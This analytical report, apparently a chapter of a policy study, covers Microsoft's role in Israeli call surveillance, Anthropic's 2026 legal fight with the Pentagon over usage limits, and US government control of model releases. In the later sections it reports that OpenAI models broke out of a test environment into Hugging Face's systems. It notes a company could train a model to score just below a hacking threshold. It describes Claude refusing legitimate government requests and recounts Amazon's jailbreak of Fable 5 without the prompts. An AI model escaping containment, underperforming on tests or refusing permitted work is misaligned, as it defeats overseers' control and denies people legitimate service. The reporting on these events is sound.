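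Even if such an argument succeeded, it would do little for the people on the recordings. It would make Israel responsible for Microsoft's part as well as its own, without making Microsoft responsible for anything. Human rights treaties bind states, and the International Criminal Court can try individuals but not companies. An executive could in principle face charges there for assisting a war crime, but under the court's statute prosecutors would have to prove that the assistance was "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. That would be hard if the executive said the project was about cybersecurity.

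To address these gaps, Opinio Juris' *Upstream Harms* (2026) argues that investigators who use public information should study the suppliers and infrastructure behind state violence, so that they can intervene earlier instead of documenting the destruction afterwards.

### What companies owe under the UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under these non-binding principles, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government does, and regularly check for harm, a process known as *human rights due diligence*. How a company should respond to a harm depends on its connection to that harm.

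| Connection to the harm | What the company should do | When this would describe Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop, and provide a remedy | If storing the calls was itself an abuse that Microsoft committed |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop contributing, press the customer to change, and help provide a remedy | If its staff helped build the system when they knew or should have known its purpose |
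| Its services are directly linked to the harm | Press the customer to change, and consider ending the relationship | If the ministry misused an ordinary service without Microsoft's knowledge |

Microsoft says that it follows the Guiding Principles, and its summary mentions all three kinds of connection, but the company has not said which one applies here. Its claim that it did not know about the surveillance points to the last row. The reported daily work with the unit's engineers points to the middle row, as does a remark by one intelligence source, who said that Microsoft's local executives were told the unit had run out of space for audio files and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The difference matters to the people on the recordings because a company whose services are only linked to a harm has no duty to provide a remedy itself. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine*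 (2025) reports that leading rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that was contributing to abuses by the Israeli authorities.

Microsoft's follow-up consists of stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of security clearances, periodic policy reviews, more guidance for employees, and a new channel for them to report concerns, anonymously if they wish. Any of these measures might catch the next case earlier, but they offer nothing to people whose calls the unit had already stored. The investors complain that the summary sets no deadlines and does not mention remedy.

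The investors' proposal is on the agenda again at Microsoft's annual meeting on 8 December 2026, this time with support from holders of more than $300 million in shares. The board recommends voting against it, according to *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors. The proposal only requests a report, so the board could decline to publish one even if a majority voted in favour.

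## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response, 2026

Israel's defence ministry could do little to Microsoft when the company disabled services the ministry used. Anthropic refused a demand from its own government, which could punish it in ways that no foreign customer could.

### Two limits in a military contract

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received contracts with the same ceiling. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

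Anthropic's policy let military users use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks targets without a person's approval. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov, the version for national security work, and could not alter the model or shut it off once it was running on military systems.

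In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put such a clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A capable model could, for example, combine the records that agencies already buy from data brokers into profiles of millions of people.

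Another dispute made officials warier. An Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), relying on press reports that Anthropic filed in court, identifies the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

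On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Amodei's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

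Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to comply. Hegseth then announced the designation and told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notices under two laws. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

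### What the rival companies accepted

xAI had agreed to the "all lawful" standard for classified systems in February. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Its contract allowed all lawful purposes, and added that the Pentagon would not let the system direct autonomous weapons on its own where law, regulation or department policy required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI got an amendment stating that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In April Google reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose" for classified work. Its contract stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions.

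The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, an Australian commentary, finds it confusing that OpenAI claimed the same safeguards the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic. The safeguards differ in who can change them. OpenAI's weapons clause is only as strict as current law and Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can loosen it by rewriting its policy. Anthropic's limit would have stayed until Anthropic agreed to change it. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, but the published wording on weapons supports his criticism. On surveillance, the amended clause comes closer to what Anthropic wanted, though the word "intentionally" could still allow the military to collect Americans' data while targeting someone else, as happens under Section 702.

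The rival companies were also divided internally. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic while their employers took on the military work.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the laws Hegseth had used send challenges to different places.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
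|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |
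| Position in November | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

In San Francisco, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. She held that § 3252 covers covert attacks on military systems, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found the evidence thin. It was essentially a four-page memo that Michael had written one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, not by the official negotiating the contract. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The government's lawyers later dropped that claim because the company had no such access.

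Lin based her finding of unlawful retaliation largely on the government's own words. Michael had written that the risk rose when Anthropic began to act in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement. American courts give the government more freedom to react to criticism when it is buying something than when it is governing. Lin decided that Hegseth was governing when he told contractors to drop Anthropic even for non-military work. The government conceded that no statute allowed this. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the penalties, but she rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Under her order, the Pentagon can still buy its AI from someone else.

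The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

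The final ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and so manipulates how it works. He accepted that the company did this with "noble intentions", as RedState quotes him, but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company rejected an essential contract term, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) had pointed out in its brief that it did not receive the written determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

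Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

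The majority is persuasive about who the law covers, since Congress wrote "any person", but less so about what conduct counts. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and if the phrase covers openly designing a product to refuse some tasks, it also covers much ordinary business. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government department over unpaid bills would now be a supply-chain risk.

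Because the two laws are worded differently, both courts could be right about what a supply-chain risk is, but their findings about why Hegseth acted are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive, while the appeals court saw "no causal connection" between the company's speech and the designation. Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, which explains part of the difference. But the same officials issued both designations at the same time, after the same dispute.

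On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that applies to almost any contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek 2026, later report).

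Full courts rarely grant such requests. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. Until it does, contractors have to treat the FASCSA order as binding, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

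### The case for the government

The Pentagon had a real problem whatever Anthropic's motives were. A supplier's training shapes what a model will refuse to do, and nobody can identify all those refusals by inspecting the finished model. Testers can try only some of the situations that a war will produce. PJ Media reports that the court record describes Claude refusing government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic later fixed the problems, but an officer mid-operation could not have waited for that. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects, however, to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses when the military depends on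 that supplier.

This argument is good for refusals that come from training but weaker for the two limits in dispute, which were promises in a contract. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic could have sued or declined to supply the next model, but it could not have switched Claude off. The risk is also not unique to Anthropic. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI announced that it would run its models for the Pentagon from the cloud, using its own safety filters and cleared staff, which seems to give it more opportunity to interfere than Anthropic had. An official who worried only about a supplier's power to alter or restrict a model would have had more reason to worry about OpenAI. By the end of the California case, the government's remaining objection to Anthropic in particular was that it did not trust the company.

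The government also appeals to democracy. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and Katsas wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The next supplier to set conditions may set worse ones. Musk, for instance, refused to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea, putting his own judgement in place of two governments'. The Strategist considers the Pentagon's position defensible for now, provided that civilians can hold the military to account. It doubts that governments can remain mere customers and occasional regulators as AI spreads through security and civil life, and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised the prospect of nationalisation.

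However, voters also elect Congress, and the administration paid little attention to it. Under § 3252, Hegseth had to tell congressional committees which less drastic measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that left this out. The requirement for human judgement over autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own policy, which a secretary can rewrite without a vote. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, one official could therefore set many of the limits on his own department.

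The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere, which Anthropic never disputed. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. The argument gives much less support to a penalty designed to drive away the company's other customers. Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, observes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used law instead.

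### The agencies that went on using Claude

Several agencies acted on Trump's order so quickly that the government at first looked like a single actor, but Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence that some of the other bodies it sued, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, had done anything. Within hours, the State Department was cancelling "everything with Anthropic", the government's personnel office had blocked Claude, and the agency that buys technology for other departments had removed it from their shared AI service. The Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security departments followed within days.

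The government did not stay united for long. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and offered selected organisations access to it for defensive work. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, by mid-April the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, and the White House budget office was preparing rules so that other agencies could. NASA had cut off at least some access to Claude only weeks before. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was arguing in two courts that Anthropic's products endangered national security. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. Techdirt reported that the administration changed direction again in June and imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models.

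The military reportedly used Claude in the first strikes on Iran, hours after Trump told agencies to stop using it. The six-month transition allowed this, but it shows how hard the model was to remove at short notice. Anthropic had been the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, and the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. The appeals court saw no problem with the government's continued work with Anthropic, which it described as limited. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that this description was factually wrong.

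These differences mattered to Anthropic, which kept some government customers while it fought others. They mattered less to people whom a military system might watch or attack, because the agencies disagreed about whether to use Claude, not about the "all lawful uses" clause. One secretary settled that clause for the whole Pentagon in a memo.

### What the refusal cost and whom it protected

Google lost a contract when it gave up Project Maven, but Hegseth threatened Anthropic with much larger losses. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, while the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration,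 which is unrelated to defence.

Anthropic had an interest in a large estimate of its losses, and most of those losses did not occur. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records Justice Department lawyers telling the court that defence contractors could keep using Claude in work for other customers. Lin's injunction stopped the wider boycott. The government later cited Anthropic's rising revenue and valuation as evidence that it had suffered no real stigma, but Lin replied that figures from after the injunction proved little. Anthropic stayed in business and went public in November.

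Anthropic therefore passes the refusal test, but it had advantages many suppliers lack. It earned most of its money outside the Pentagon, could pay for two lawsuits at once, and found a judge willing to act within three weeks. A small company that sold only to the military would probably have signed. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. In the ministry and chatbot example, a company refuses when a deal would lose it money. The threat of designation makes refusing expensive too, so a company may accept terms it would otherwise turn down. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, other companies will have to consider that threat whenever they negotiate with the Pentagon.

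The replacement test gives a bleaker result. Hegseth said in February that he had many other vendors, and within about two months xAI, OpenAI and Google had all agreed to lawful-use terms for classified work. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the two uses it objected to, but the military could still pursue them with another model. The Pentagon lost time and a model that Hegseth had praised, but it kept its contract terms. An analyst who treated the government and its AI companies as one actor, and so ignored the dispute and assumed the military would get frontier AI on its own terms, would have been nearly right.

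The refusal may still have had some effect on those terms. OpenAI added its surveillance clause only after the dispute had drawn attention to the first version of its contract, and the Pentagon probably would not have offered the clause unprompted. The clause protects Americans, but neither it nor Anthropic's own limit on surveillance covers foreigners, whose communications Claude could help the military analyse throughout. Anthropic could take the government to court over how it had been treated. An American whose records an agency had fed into a model would have to find out before suing, and would not be a party to any of these contracts.

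## Who controlled model releases and safety rules in the United States in 2026

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the military could use a model it had already bought. From June 2026, the government and AI companies also had to settle who could release new models and who would write the safety rules for them. That month, officials forced Anthropic's two best models off the market and vetted the first customers for OpenAI's. In September, President Trump left the safety rules largely to the companies.

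### The June order

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump cancelled a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit their safety tests to the government. Officials grew more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic showed how well its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws. A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump rejected the draft, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

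The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Companies may then give the government early access to such a model and work with officials to choose its first outside users. The scheme is voluntary, and one clause rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials treated unfairly could not sue under it. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the review periods and lists of trusted partners could still become requirements in practice.

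Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. Until then, a company with a new model to launch had no procedure to follow.

### Amazon's report and the loss of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

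Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic about it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials that was meant to be about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. He did so that day, and added that the hacking abilities of every frontier model worried him. This account comes from *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which relied partly on people familiar with Amazon. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

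Amazon's report probably explains the timing of the decision better than the decision itself. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos and then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic, but the episode had already damaged officials' trust in Anthropic.

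On the morning of 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new models. At 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes, citing a national security threat they did not describe, according to an Anthropic source. Anthropic still refused. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model. The US government took about a day to remove Fable 5 after Jassy's call, while regulators in Beijing took ten days to stop Ant's listing after Jack Ma's speech.

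Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, which lets the Commerce Department tell a named company that it needs a licence for a particular product without first writing a general rule. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

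Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity* that foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export before. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic had sued within days of the Pentagon designating it a supply-chain risk. This time it complied and negotiated, perhaps because it was preparing to list its shares and every week offline gave customers a reason to switch to a rival.

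### Was Fable 5 dangerous?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the prompts were the ordinary questions defenders ask. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its product, but its claim is easier to check than the government's because it named the models, while Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger.

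Officials had a better argument about Mythos than about the jailbreak. If a model can find serious flaws in the software that banks and power companies use, one successful attack could do much more harm than a few weeks' delay. Anthropic itself had told the public that Mythos-class abilities were too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a company that keeps calling its product a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually. The argument about Mythos supports careful testing before the launch, but it is a weaker explanation of why officials who knew the launch date waited until three days after it, or why they acted over something that models already on sale could do.

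Officials close to Trump had already been attacking Anthropic for months, and a source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of the company's "lack of seriousness". Officials may have cared about safety and found Anthropic careless, or they may have wanted to punish it. Outsiders could not tell which, because the government published neither its evidence nor its criteria.

### The terms of return

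On 26 June another letter let approved American organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

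Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, provide staff for joint research, and reserve some of its computing power for government testing. Each of these measures might make a dangerous release less likely. But officials had obtained them by taking a product off the market under a legal theory that no court had examined, and a company with more to hide could have offered similar concessions to get its product back.

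Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop an unsafe release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Foreign customers had the least say. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and usually had no claim under their contracts. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Anthropic had opposed the American official's order, but that made little difference to France because the company still carried it out and stopped the service within five hours. For foreigners who depend on access, the one-actor model gives the right prediction even when the company objects.

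### OpenAI's approved customers

Two weeks after Fable 5 went offline, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked it to release the model to a small group of partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested it.

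OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, described the early users as "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". In a memo to staff that The Information obtained, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Quartz (2026) reported 20 partners. According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, OpenAI sent names to officials, who sent back feedback. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

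The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department that tests models, examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI launched it widely on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during talks with US officials but gave no details, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). A White House official disputed press reports that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

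That was legally correct, since OpenAI could have refused, but it was hard to believe four weeks after Fable 5, when OpenAI had just seen what happened to a rival that did. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calls the result an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. It also leaves nobody clearly responsible, whereas under a licensing law an official would have signed off on the release. If GPT-5.6 had helped someone attack a hospital, OpenAI could have said that the government had tested the model and vetted its first users, and the White House could have answered that the decision was OpenAI's.

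### A framework that only some companies could read

On 4 August the White House showed a group of leading AI companies the framework that the June order called for. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. The order did not require publication, and the benchmark was classified. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that Nvidia staff took part in the meetings.

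Some secrecy makes sense, because a published test of hacking ability would show attackers what to ask for, and a company could train its model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason applies to the list of companies that get early access to the most powerful models, or to the procedure for challenging a decision. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the public and much of the industry knew neither the thresholds nor the trusted partners, and that a source said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. A small developer could therefore be subject to rules that its largest competitors had read but it had not. In September, a coalition of outside groups asked for the text, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed it to write a law.

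### The September accord

In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that the company believed it had sealed off. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that rules about public release could not have prevented this, because it happened while OpenAI was still testing the models.

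On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now includes xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official term for AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories met officials again on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

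| Layer of control | What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from entering other systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
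| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the team's and auditor's reports and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Unlike the June order, the accord applies inside the companies, where the Hugging Face intrusion began. That makes it more relevant to the danger than a test before release. However, each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets no single testing method. The companies are to agree on standards among themselves. As of 3 December, nobody had fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays a report by the American outlet Semafor.

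A company faces no penalty under the accord if it misses a date or ignores its auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised it as "tremendous self-policing", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism in it. The text leaves open turning the commitments into law "over time". In 2023, when the models were much weaker, President Biden brokered similar promises, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes.

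The accord is still consistent with the June crackdown. After the Fable order, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that it seemed settled that the government would decide which models are too dangerous (Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*). By October that was true of single releases, since Lutnick could still send another letter, but the companies had the lead on general rules. This division suits both sides because officials can still threaten any company they choose, and the companies avoid duties that a court could enforce. Competitors and the public would gain most from published rules that bind everyone.

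### The government's own testers

A government that leaves auditing to the companies can still check their work if it has good testers. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced new agreements with AI developers. Few others outside the companies have as much access to their models. According to NIST (2026), the center's parent agency, the center often receives models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified environments.

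The U.S. centre for AI safety has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November. One director lasted only days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent leader since, and the head of its parent institute is acting director.

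In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. As late as 23 July, it and Britain's AI Security Institute had published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money, which is plausible for such a small office. But if staff reported informally, there would be few records for a court or congressional committee to request later.

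OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests it did not want an uninformed regulator. But a company that must wait for government tests before a launch also has a business reason to want more testers.

### Has the industry captured Washington?

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts from a model of the public interest. If the public interest requires independent testers with published criteria and the power to stop a dangerous release, then policy moved in the industry's favour when Trump dropped the May draft and again when he endorsed self-policing. The best evidence of pressure is the reported calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. But the industry did not get everything it wanted, since companies that wanted 14 days got 30.

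The companies also spend heavily on politics. In their disclosures for 2025, Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying, more than twice the testing centre's yearly budget, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz support, raised $125 million in 2025 to back candidates friendly to AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. The primary was expensive, and the industry did not win it. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. One primary is weak evidence against capture, however, because candidates elsewhere may soften their positions to keep the fund from spending against them.

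Attempts to override state AI laws are a better test, since much of the industry has wanted that for years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order calling for a federal framework to override state laws the administration considers harmful to innovation (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry group, asked for the same in its *Response to WH Executive Order*. The White House produced its framework in 2026, but it remained a proposal (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Meanwhile Illinois passed a law requiring safety audits, and in October California created a process for validating AI auditors. Even with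 the president's support, the industry had not secured a federal override.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies may use safety fears to win rules that protect them from competitors. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials that met the signatories in December. Someone in both posts could use what he learns in one to press the companies in the other, or could find it awkward to prosecute companies that his colleagues are praising. The investigation's results will be better evidence of whether either happens than its opening was.

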